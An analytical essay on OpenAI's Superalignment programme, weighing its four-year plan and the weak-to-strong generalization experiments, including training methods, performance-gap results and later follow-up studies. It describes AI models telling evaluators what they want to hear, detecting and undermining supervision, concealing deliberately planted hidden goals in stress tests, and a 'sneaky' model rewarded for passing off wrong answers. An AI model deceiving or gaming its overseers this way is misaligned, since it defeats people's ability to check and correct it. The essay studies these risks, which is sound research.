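# OpenAI's superalignment research measured against its four-year goal

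## The four-year goal and what would count as meeting it

OpenAI announced its Superalignment research programme on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, written by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The two were to lead a new team that had four years, until July 2027, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem, but dissolved the team in May 2024, after about ten months. Several of the team's papers came out after it was dissolved.

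Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, including when they cannot check the result. This is different from making the system capable. Leike drew the distinction in July 2023, speaking with Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the research podcast AXRP. He said that a model that has read nearly everything will have a good idea of what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to act on that. He compared a model that fails to do so to a very competent sociopath, who understands other people's wishes and disregards them.

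A superintelligence is an AI system much smarter than humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more familiar term, describes a lower level, at which a system performs well across a wide range of mental tasks, as most people do. *AISN 14*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, suggests that the gap between a superintelligence and humans could be like the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Leike and Sutskever chose the higher level because they were unsure how fast the technology would develop, thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and preferred to aim at the harder target.

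### Why OpenAI expected human feedback to fail

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but does not readily follow instructions. The main technique for turning it into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes using a sequence that resembles the one behind ChatGPT. The model produces several responses to the same input, and paid contractors rate them. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that its responses score highly with the reward model. Training uses the reward model's scores because contractors could not rate enough responses themselves.

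This worked far better than Leike had expected when he began. He and two colleagues reported in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that people preferred InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, to a model a hundred times larger that had only been pretrained. The fine-tuning took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

RLHF depends on human raters judging answers correctly. If they cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the reward model learns to score convincingness, and the last stage then pushes the assistant towards more of it. Leike and his colleagues wrote in 2022 that models might learn to tell their evaluators what they want to hear. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated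 code. Nobody could reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, so raters could not provide the judgements that RLHF needs.

Leike and Sutskever mentioned two further assumptions that might break down. The first is that a model will behave well in deployment on cases unlike those in its training. The second is that a model cannot detect and undermine supervision during training.

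All this was a forecast in 2023, when no broadly superhuman model existed to test whether RLHF would fail. Leike described it to Filan as a widely held belief that he shared. The reasoning is hard to fault, but it doesn't specify a date or level of capability at which the failure should begin.

### The plan

Leike and Sutskever planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person. Their team would make sure it was aligned, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align a superintelligence.

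OpenAI's 2022 approach already had AI systems helping people evaluate other systems and eventually doing most of the research themselves, with people reviewing it. Leike and his colleagues listed its weak points, including that it gave too little weight to robustness and interpretability (roughly, how a model handles unusual or hostile inputs, and what goes on inside it). The 2023 plan made these two a single step of their own. Another weak point was that a model good enough to help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use unless it had already been aligned, and the new plan addressed that problem directly.

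"Roughly human-level" is an imprecise term because AI abilities vary by task. Leike told Filan that language models were already far better than people at recalling facts and worse at arithmetic, so he expected automation to proceed task by task rather than employee by employee. He wanted AI systems to eventually do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If people still do one task in a hundred, the same staff can handle about a hundred times as much work. Some of the tasks are ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as running experiments, and Leike assumed that the wider industry would automate those anyway. His team's job was to automate the rest, such as deciding which experiment would improve oversight or what to do after finishing a paper.

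Before handing over any of this, the team had to align the automated researcher itself. The announcement divides that work into three parts.

**A training method that scales.** RLHF requires a signal about which outputs are good, and the team had two ideas for getting one on tasks too hard for people to judge well alone. The first is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate the work. In Leike's simplest example, one model writes a program, a second model (the critique model) points out a possible bug, and a person only has to confirm that the bug is real. The approach relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. Developers can also repeat the process, using each aligned assistant to help supervise a system on a harder task.

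The second idea, generalization, is to leave the supervision imperfect and study what a strong model learns from it. If a model trained only on problems that people can judge also does the right thing on problems they cannot, people do not have to supervise the harder problems. Leike had originally hoped to avoid depending on this, because neural networks often do badly on cases unlike their training data and researchers poorly understand why. He told Filan that he had since begun to ask what would follow if they understood this better.

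**Validation.** Training can produce a system that tries to help, or one that only appears to, and the two may look the same from the outside. Leike therefore wanted developers to keep some checks out of the training process, because passing a test reveals little about a model that was selected for passing it. The announcement names two such checks. One is robustness, which here means an automated search for inputs that bring out problematic behaviour. The other is automated interpretability, which uses AI to search a model's internal workings for signs of trouble, because people could not inspect every part of a large network. Leike thought interpretability was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, and said it had so far produced no "slam dunk" on language models. He said a slam dunk would be a technique that reveals something previously unknown about a reward model the size of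 GPT-4.

**Stress tests.** The last part is to train misaligned models deliberately and find out whether the checks catch them. The aim is to detect misalignment, not to fix it. Leike described giving a model a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase or running a Python command that does nothing, and then measuring how much help it needs to keep the goal hidden when examined. He argued that without such a test, the team would be making deception harder with no idea how hard it had become.

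Once an automated researcher had passed all these tests, its first task would be to align its successor, which would then align the next, and so on up to superintelligence. Leike expected the final solution to look very different from the methods of 2023. He hoped it would have formal guarantees, but said that no one, including him, knew what it would be.

Burns and colleagues restated the plan that December, but wrote that the first model able to automate alignment research would probably already be superhuman in important respects. That makes the first hand-over harder than the phrase "roughly human-level" implies. They assumed that pretrained models would be highly intelligent without having long-term goals of their own. They also assumed that moderately superhuman systems would be enough to finish the alignment work and would exist for long enough before superintelligence to do it, and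 that nobody would have to settle deep questions about human values first. They did not regard these assumptions as valid by default, and said researchers should test them.

### The stated tests of success

Filan asked whether the four-year goal was only to build the automated researcher. Leike said the researcher was a means to the goal, which was to have the technical methods for aligning a system vastly smarter than people that might also run much faster and work alongside many copies of itself. He excluded misuse, governance and the choice of which values to align the system with. He thought these mattered but were for others to solve.

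The strictest test is in a footnote to the announcement, where OpenAI wrote that solving the problem includes "providing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety ..." that it has been solved. OpenAI's own judgment that it had succeeded would therefore not be enough. Leike stressed this in the interview, saying that people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe, and that his team could not audit OpenAI's models because it was not independent of OpenAI. He also wanted much more confidence for a superintelligence than a set of experimental evaluations could give. The same footnote includes a fallback goal. If the team could not reach very high confidence in its solutions, its findings should at least help others plan. Such findings would be useful, but they would fall well short of a solution and should not be credited as one.

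Leike also worked backwards from the deadline when Filan asked where the team ought to be along the way.

- By mid-2025 it should have a portfolio of techniques good enough that, if the team applied them, it would trust the resulting system with a large share of the research. The work still to do should by then be overwhelmingly engineering.
- By mid-2026 the automated researcher should be mostly finished.
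- By mid-2027 the team should have used it to solve superintelligence alignment.

The first two dates have passed, but Leike had made the second milestone conditional on models being capable enough by then. His team had tried to get alignment research out of GPT-4 and found that it was not smart enough to be much use. If models stayed that weak, the project would take longer but also be less urgent, which he did not regard as a failure. If superintelligence seemed likely to arrive early, the plan would have to move faster. The condition is fair, but it makes a missed date ambiguous, since the team could have lacked either a capable enough model or a way to trust it.

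A more practical test was whether the research helped to align OpenAI's products, which could show whether it was useful well before any superintelligence existed. Leike wanted such a sign, and said that if the team was doing its job well, its methods should help to align a model such as GPT-5. Burns and colleagues similarly wrote that if findings from their own line of work never proved useful with current models, that would be evidence of being on the wrong track. They suggested a milestone of aligning GPT-4 to follow instructions with supervision only as good as GPT-3 could give. They also warned that usefulness today is not sufficient, and that alignment researchers commonly go wrong by pursuing it at the expense of methods that will scale. Help with GPT-5 is a necessary sign of success at best, because a technique could improve a chatbot a great deal and still depend on people being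 able to check the chatbot's answers.

Filan also asked what would happen if capable models arrived on schedule but the alignment work was not done. "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal," Leike answered, and added that the team was accountable to that goal. He said the next steps would depend on the state of the world but did not go into much detail.

At the time, Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85%, up from perhaps 60% a year before. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that stood at 15%. The two estimates differ less than they seem to, because the market was on success within four years, which Leike pointed out could be a much harder question.

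### What the team published

Half of OpenAI's earlier alignment group worked on current models, and the other half, called scalable alignment, worked on problems expected later. After ChatGPT's success, the work on current models spread to other parts of the company, and scalable alignment became the basis of Superalignment. Leike counted about 20 people on the new team in July 2023 and expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year.

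Two papers of May 2023 come from this earlier period. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations of what single units in a smaller network respond to. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a reward model on human feedback about each step of a mathematical solution. Leike and Sutskever co-wrote both, as did several people who later co-wrote the team's papers. The work was finished before the team existed, so counting it as progress since July 2023 would overstate that progress.

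Each of the later papers has a footnote assigning it to a named part of the team, which is firmer evidence than overlapping names. Of these, only the paper by Burns and colleagues came out while the team was intact, in December 2023. That month OpenAI also announced 10 million dollars in grants for outside researchers. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* invited work on weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight, much the same directions the team was pursuing.

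The other three papers appeared after May 2024. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, studied a way of breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people might be able to interpret. McAleese and colleagues trained critique models for computer code. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models to write solutions that a weaker model can check. The last two papers list Leike's work as done while he was at OpenAI. The publication dates therefore make the research look more recent than it was. McAleese and colleagues spent several months on data collection alone, so they very probably did much of their work while the team still existed.

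| Date | Paper | Part of the plan | Link to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the team** | | | |
| May 2023 | Bills and colleagues, on explaining neurons | Validation: automated interpretability | None by name; Leike, Sutskever and later members are authors |
| May 2023 | Lightman and colleagues, on step-by-step feedback | Training: scalable oversight | None by name; Leike, Sutskever and later members are authors |
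| **During the team** | | | |
| December 2023 | Burns and colleagues, on weak-to-strong generalization | Training: generalization | Footnote: Superalignment Generalization team |
| **After May 2024** | | | |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues, on sparse autoencoders | Validation: interpretability | Footnote: Superalignment Interpretability team |
| Mid-2024 | McAleese and colleagues, on critique models | Training: scalable oversight | Footnote: superalignment scalable oversight team |
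| July 2024 | Kirchner and colleagues, on checkable solutions | Training: scalable oversight | Footnote: Superalignment Games team |

Three of the four papers with the team's name on them concern training, one concerns validation, and none is mainly about the stress tests. Kirchner and colleagues came closest, since their method includes a "sneaky" model that is rewarded for producing wrong solutions that pass for right ones. But they used it to make a checker more reliable on grade-school mathematics, not to test whether a whole set of alignment methods would expose a model with a hidden goal.

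## Weak-to-strong generalization: the experiment and its results

The team's December 2023 paper tests what a strong model learns from imperfect supervision. Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to study, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The large model is far more capable than its supervisor, as a superintelligence would be, but here the researchers know the correct answers and can measure how well it does. Previewing the paper a few days before its release, Burns said that most earlier work had either analysed the problems of future systems in theory or experimented on current models, where those problems mostly don't arise yet.

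It was not obvious whether the large model would do better than the small one. The training pushes the large model to imitate the small one, mistakes included. In a talk with Burns in early 2024, co-author Pavel Izmailov explained that with unlimited data and training time, the large model should end up reproducing the small model's answers exactly, and nothing would be gained. But a large pretrained model has already learned a lot about most tasks. If it can write complicated code, it presumably also has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The small model's labels then only need to indicate which of the large model's abilities to use. The researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when the large model does better than the labels it was trained on. Burns said he had conflicting intuitions about which effect would be stronger.

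### The three training runs

One of the tasks uses simple science questions. Each example pairs a question with a possible answer, and the model judges whether the answer is correct. Burns and colleagues split the examples in half and trained three models.

1. The weak supervisor is a small model that they fine-tuned on the first half with the correct labels. It then labelled the second half, making the sorts of mistakes that small models make.
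2. The strong student is a large model that they fine-tuned on the second half, using only the small model's labels.
3. The strong ceiling is another copy of the large model, fine-tuned with correct labels. Its score is an estimate of what the large model can do when the supervision is not holding it back.

The main measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the three scores on test examples:

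PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test examples right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5, or 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. In a real example from the talk by Burns and Izmailov, a GPT-2-level supervisor reached about 62% and GPT-4 trained on correct labels reached about 90%. Recovering half of that gap would put the student at about 76%.

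PGR is a ratio, so it does not show how large the original gap was. A PGR of 50% is 14 points of accuracy in that example but only 5 on a task where the two models are 10 points apart. Calculating PGR also requires correct labels, which would not exist for work that people cannot judge. Burns and colleagues used the labels only for evaluation, but they checked the results many times while developing their methods, which risks tuning a method to the test. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

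### The models and tasks

All the language models belong to what the paper calls the GPT-4 family. They share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differ in size, and the computing power used to pretrain them varies by a factor of about ten million. The family does not include the real GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so "GPT-2-level" means a model with ability comparable to GPT-2's. The researchers started from versions that had only been pretrained.

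They tested these models in three settings:

- **Language tasks.** They took 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, logical inference and the sentiment of a text, and turned each into yes-or-no questions. They balanced the two answers, so guessing gives 50%.
- **Chess puzzles.** The model reads the moves that led to a position and has to write the best next move. There is only one right answer. The supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles.
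- **Reward modelling.** The model reads a conversation and two possible replies, and has to predict which reply a human rater preferred. It gives each reply a score and turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The data came from the collection that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's own reward models.

The range of tasks and model sizes is the study's main strength, because a result on one dataset with one pair of models could easily be a fluke. But outsiders cannot repeat all of it, because the ChatGPT data is proprietary and the plots label the language datasets with numbers instead of names for confidentiality. OpenAI released code for running similar experiments.

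### Results of plain training

In the simplest version, which the paper calls naive fine-tuning, the student trains only on the weak labels. In all three settings, students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, but by very different amounts.

On the language tasks, even the weakest supervisors allowed a much larger student to recover more than 20% of the gap. The share grew with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. The growth with student size is encouraging because it means the result did not get worse as students became more capable relative to their supervisors.

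The paper gives two figures for how much GPT-4 recovers when a very small model supervises it. The introduction puts typical recovery at about half with a GPT-2-level supervisor, while a later section gives a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The two figures may refer to supervisors of slightly different size. Burns and colleagues used the lower figure as the baseline for the improvements described below.

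In chess, by contrast, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and passed 40% only when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. For any given supervisor, a larger student recovered a smaller share of the gap. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. The pretraining data included games between fairly strong players, so the models could already play quite well, and poor labels could make them worse.

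Reward modelling gave the weakest results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. The plots in the conference version by Burns and colleagues show accuracies between about 60% and 72%. The gap is therefore at most about 12 points, and a student that recovers a tenth of it judges replies at most about one point more accurately than its supervisor.

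An audience member at Burns's preview talk asked whether the language results need weak supervision at all, since a large model might do as well if simply asked. Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting, which leaves the model unchanged and puts the instructions, and sometimes a few solved examples, into its input. On seven of the language tasks, prompting GPT-4 with five examples labelled by the weak supervisor worked about as well as plain fine-tuning on weak labels, or better. Prompting worked poorly with smaller models, and fine-tuning with the paper's best method generally still beat it. The language results therefore partly reflect how easy these tasks already were for GPT-4.

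Another experiment supports the idea that weak labels bring out an ability the model already has. The researchers used correct labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the internal activity of GPT-4-family models. It reached 72% accuracy on average, against 82% for full fine-tuning with correct labels. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then fitted the classifier, accuracy rose to 78%, well above what the student itself achieved. Training on flawed labels had made the right answer easier to find inside the model, even where the student did not give it. This is not yet a usable method, because the classifier still needed correct labels. EleutherAI, a research group that later ran its own experiments, describes the proposed explanation similarly, saying that the intended task may already be prominent in the strong model, while the weak model's flawed shortcuts are not.

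### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues then tried to recover more of the gap. Each of their three main methods helped in some settings but not all. A dash in the table marks a combination for which they reported no result.

| Setting | Plain training | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Generative fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student; often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student | Small gains | — |
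| Chess puzzles | Near zero to above 40% | — | Substantial gains, especially for larger students | — |
| Reward modelling | About 10% | No gain | No gain | 10 to 20 points higher |

The confidence loss discourages the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. Plain training penalises the student whenever it departs from the weak label, even when the student is right. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the training curves often showed its accuracy rising and then falling within the first pass through the data, as it began to pick up the supervisor's mistakes.

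Their remedy was to train the student partly on its own predictions. Let *s* be the student's estimate that the answer is "yes", *w* the weak supervisor's estimate, and *ŝ* the student's estimate rounded to a definite 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The loss that training tries to minimise is then:

L = (1 − α) · CE(*s*, *w*) + α · CE(*s*, *ŝ*)

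The number α sets how much weight the student's own prediction gets. The formula amounts to training the student towards a single target, (1 − α) · *w* + α · *ŝ*. Suppose the weak supervisor puts the chance of "yes" at 30% and the student puts it at 80%, which rounds to 100%. Plain training pulls the student down towards 30%. With α at 0.75, the target is a quarter of 30% plus three quarters of 100%, or 82.5%, so the student still answers "yes", with slightly more confidence.

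The researchers started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so that the weak labels dominate while the student is still learning what the task is. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the examples in each batch counted as "yes", to match the balanced datasets. Setting the threshold this way made little difference for most pairs of models but helped significantly in a few cases. It requires knowing roughly how common each answer should be and is only practical when there are few possible answers, which would be a problem for open-ended work such as writing a program.

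With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. When the two models differed greatly in size, using correct labels to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR under plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. This is evidence that the loss worked as intended, by preventing much of the copying. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, also warns against training the strong model for too long on weak labels.

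The 80% figure makes the result sound closer to success than it is. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Burns and colleagues wrote that the resulting model, though based on GPT-4, typically performs somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The method also worked unevenly. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it could make results worse when supervisor and student were close in size. Izmailov said it made results worse on two or three of the 22 datasets, mostly ones where larger models did not reliably improve even with correct labels. Burns, more cautiously, had said it brought large improvements on about three quarters of the tasks.

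A listener at the talk by Burns and Izmailov raised a more basic worry that the new loss encourages a strong model to put its own view of a task first. Burns replied that he thought of the approach less as passing alignment from one model to another than as people communicating what they want to a model more capable than they are. His reply clarifies the aim but doesn't resolve the worry. The confidence loss strengthens whatever the student already leans towards, which helps only if the student leans towards the answer people intended. There is good reason to expect this on a science question, but less reason to expect it on a question about the model's own conduct.

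### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping replaces one large step up in model size with several small ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for an even larger one, and so on up to the largest. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes between the first supervisor and the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

This setup is a small-scale version of the chain of successors at the end of the Superalignment plan. Alignment researchers had discussed the idea for years, but mostly as an abstract proposal, and the setup made it possible to run an experiment.

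On chess, accuracy under plain training levelled off as the student grew, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. The gain in PGR was largest for the largest students. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping produced only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

The researchers' explanation is that bootstrapping in small steps helps only when a large size difference between student and supervisor limits recovery. On chess, students recovered much less when they were far larger than their supervisor, so reducing the difference helped. On reward modelling, they recovered little whatever the difference. If this explanation is right, a chain of models will not help on tasks where students recover little at each step. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. They also left open whether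 training models on other models' output over many rounds would gradually degrade them.

### Generative fine-tuning

Only one method improved reward modelling. It is based on a guess that the task is so hard because a pretrained model may have no prominent internal representation of which of two replies people would prefer, which would leave little for training on weak labels to elicit.

To fix this, the researchers added a step before the usual training. They fine-tuned the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and replies, as in pretraining, without using the human ratings. They included the replies that raters had ranked worst, so that this step would not reveal which ones people preferred. They then trained the student on the weak supervisor's judgements.

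The extra step raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 points. It also improved the strong ceiling, so for a fair comparison Burns and colleagues measured the student against a ceiling model that had gone through the same step. Some information may still have leaked in, because people or stronger models had written some of the replies. When they also stopped training at the best possible moment, the PGR reached about 30 to 40%, close to the results in the other two settings. But they found that moment by checking against the correct labels, which they called cheating, so the method isn't usable, though the result shows what a better stopping rule might achieve.

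Many other methods had little success. Training only on the labels that the weak supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70 to 80%. The researchers also tried several standard ways of limiting how far fine-tuning can change a model, losses designed for noisy labels, and training the student to answer reworded questions consistently, none of which helped much. These were quick trials without careful tuning, so they don't rule the ideas out.

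### Easy problems and hard ones

In the main experiments, the student trains on wrong labels as well as right ones. Burns and colleagues also tested a variant they called easy-to-hard generalization, in which people would supervise only the problems they can judge. To test it, they trained models on easy examples with correct labels.

Chess puzzles suit this test because each has a difficulty rating based on how people do on it. Models trained only on puzzles rated 1,200 or below improved on average, often even on puzzles somewhat harder than any they had trained on. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than the same model without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, the largest models often did well after training only on easy examples, although adding harder ones generally helped. The chess result is a warning for the plan because the models didn't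 improve on the hardest puzzles even though the supervision contained no mistakes.

### Why reward modelling matters most

Burns and colleagues presented their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in deployed systems. They claimed that weak-to-strong generalization is common, that simple methods can greatly increase it, and that plain training on weak labels leaves a large gap. The first two claims are well supported within the settings they tested. They drew a conclusion about RLHF from the third. In the December 2023 text, they treated their results as a whole as evidence that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". In the peer-reviewed version, presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2024, they wrote only that it "may" scale poorly.

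The softer wording fits the evidence better because the experiments cover only one stage of RLHF, reward model training, and use a small model's mistakes in place of human ones. Within those limits, a reward model that recovers a tenth of the gap is only slightly better than its supervisor at judging work, so an assistant trained against it would be rewarded for work that looks good at that level.

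This is also why the weakest of the three results deserves the most weight. Developers align assistants with RLHF, the process that produced the ChatGPT data, not by having them classify film reviews or solve chess puzzles. One of the researchers' main goals was a reward model that could judge work beyond human ability, which they could then use to train a superhuman assistant. Burns told his preview audience that reward modelling was "arguably what we care about even more", and that his team still did not know how to get good results on it.

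Burns and Izmailov said in their later talk that they did not really understand why the ChatGPT preference task was so much harder. The lack of a prominent internal representation is a reasonable guess, and the gain from generative fine-tuning is consistent with it. Without an explanation, it is difficult to predict which other tasks would behave like the science questions and which like the ChatGPT preferences.

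The reinforcement learning that follows could make matters worse, because it pushes the assistant to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences. They did not train an assistant with any of them, and they left for future work the question of whether such models would remain reliable under this kind of optimization. Burns had said that using only GPT-2 as a supervisor to align GPT-4 as well as people already had would be a huge milestone, though not a solution to alignment. The paper did not reach that milestone, and its reward modelling results suggest it was still a long way off.

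## Whether results with weak model supervisors carry over to superhuman systems

OpenAI's experiments used a small model in place of human supervisors and GPT-4 in place of a superintelligence. The results bear on the four-year goal only if these substitutes are similar enough to what they stand for. Burns and colleagues named two possible differences, either of which could make the results look too good. A superhuman model would probably be far better at copying its human supervisors than GPT-4 was at copying a small model. GPT-4's training data also included plenty of human-level work on the test tasks, whereas nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to train on.

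### Copying the supervisor

Training rewards a student model for repeating its supervisor's mistakes, so a model supervised by people could do well by predicting what a person would say about each example, without using its own knowledge. Alignment theorists called this the human simulator problem before the Superalignment team existed. Language models learn from human writing, so a superhuman one would have had extensive practice at predicting people, whereas GPT-4 had no such practice at predicting GPT-2-level models.

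In the main results, students under plain training often agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were right, which can only happen if the students repeat some of the mistakes. But larger students repeated fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggested that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit. If so, this raises GPT-4's score but weakens the analogy to humans supervising superhuman models, because human errors may be much easier for a superhuman model to reproduce.

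"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested an extreme case by making the supervisor's labels trivial to copy. A sentence added to every prompt gave the supervisor's verdict as an opinion and asked what the model thought. On the language tasks, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 under plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The last average is indistinguishable from zero, given its uncertainty of 0.108, although the student still recovered a noticeable share of the gap on several tasks.

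The test is harsher than real conditions, since a superhuman model would have to work out what its supervisors think instead of reading it in the prompt. But the test still shows that the 80% result depended on the small model's mistakes being hard to copy.

How much a student improves on its supervisor also depends on the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes. In a small experiment on the science questions, Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features taken from a mid-sized model's internal activity. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it barely improved on them. When the researchers instead made equally accurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, the student did much better than its labels. Finally, they added random noise to a supervisor's own labels. The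 student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the noise, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" compared several sets of training labels for language tasks, all equally accurate but with different mistakes. One set had a small model's real mistakes, and another had random ones. In others, the mistakes fell on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples that a strong model trained on correct labels was least sure about, or those it got right most confidently. Results varied widely between the sets. Strong models trained on these labels picked up the mistakes on long prompts much faster than the small model's real mistakes, while with random mistakes they often kept improving throughout training.

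A strong student model could average out people's careless mistakes, but it could also learn their shared misconceptions and their tendency to give fluent writing too much credit. The experiments contain no human labels with these errors, so they cannot show which type would dominate.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a related result for a simplified student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels: the supervisors' accuracy alone does not determine whether the student improves on them. In one example, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two scenarios, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The scenarios differ only in whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. The student filters out errors that it cannot represent and inherits the rest. A superhuman model could presumably represent almost any human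 error, which is the unfavourable case.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeats OpenAI's set-up with openly available models, using 10,000 examples for training and 5,000 for testing. Gains from weak supervision were consistently larger on tasks where the weak and strong models were less similar.

A bound proved by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, helps to explain why some disagreement with the supervisor is necessary:

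student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C · √(disagreement between student and supervisor)

C is a positive constant, and the errors and the disagreement are differences between predicted probabilities. The student can beat its supervisor only to the extent that the two disagree, and plain training pushes their disagreement towards zero. The bound therefore fits OpenAI's finding that the confidence loss helps by letting the student disagree. But disagreement does not guarantee improvement, because a matching upper bound allows the student to be worse than its supervisor by the same amount.

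Yao and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are tiny by current standards, using 4,000 examples in each part of the experiment. The models had to predict which of two replies people had preferred as less harmful, a task similar to the reward modelling on which OpenAI's students did worst. Students trained by better supervisors performed better, as the theory predicts.

### What the model had already read

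Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data included questions much like their science questions in some form, which they called pretraining leakage. Early critics of the paper thought this leakage explained much of the result. They pointed out that prompting GPT-4 with five weakly labelled examples worked about as well as plain fine-tuning. For the largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples was also competitive with full fine-tuning on many tasks. The critics argued that if so few examples are enough, the model already has the answers and the supervisor only has to bring them out.

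The OpenAI researchers had intended that, but they disagreed about how much the comparison proves. They suspected that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, which would make the prompting results a poor guide to future models, but they did not test this.

Later results on open models show how large the effect can be. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tested students on five sets of multiple-choice questions, three of which were also among OpenAI's 22 datasets. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the largest student in each of two model families.

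| | OLMo2: 1B supervisor, 13B student | Qwen3: 0.6B supervisor, 14B student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Student before training | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Student trained on filtered weak labels | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

By OpenAI's formula, the OLMo2 student trained on randomly chosen weak labels has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 83%, but the same model would have a PGR of 81% before that training. The supervisor here was not fine-tuned, unlike OpenAI's, which widens the gap. If the calculation instead starts from the small model's score after fine-tuning on correct labels (49.6%), the student still has a PGR of 77% before training on weak labels.

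Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the improvement over the untrained student. On that measure, the OLMo2 student recovered 12% and the Qwen3 student 87%. Weak labels can therefore teach a strong model something useful, but PGR alone does not show whether they did. Any study that reports PGR should also report the untrained student's score.

Burns and colleagues offered a partial answer to the leakage objection in an experiment on photographs. AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled 40,000 images for training the students. The students were simple classifiers built on two DINO models, which learn from images without labels and so had not been taught the categories. AlexNet got 56.6% of the test images right. The weaker student got 60.7% right when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct labels. For the stronger student, the figures were 64.2%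 and 74.9%. The PGR was therefore 58% for the weaker student and 42% for the stronger one.

The result shows that weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require a model to have seen labelled examples in pretraining. It doesn't show that the method would work on superhuman tasks, because people can easily recognise objects in photographs. The stronger student also recovered a smaller share of the performance gap, which is a bad sign for a method meant to work when the student is far more capable than its supervisor.

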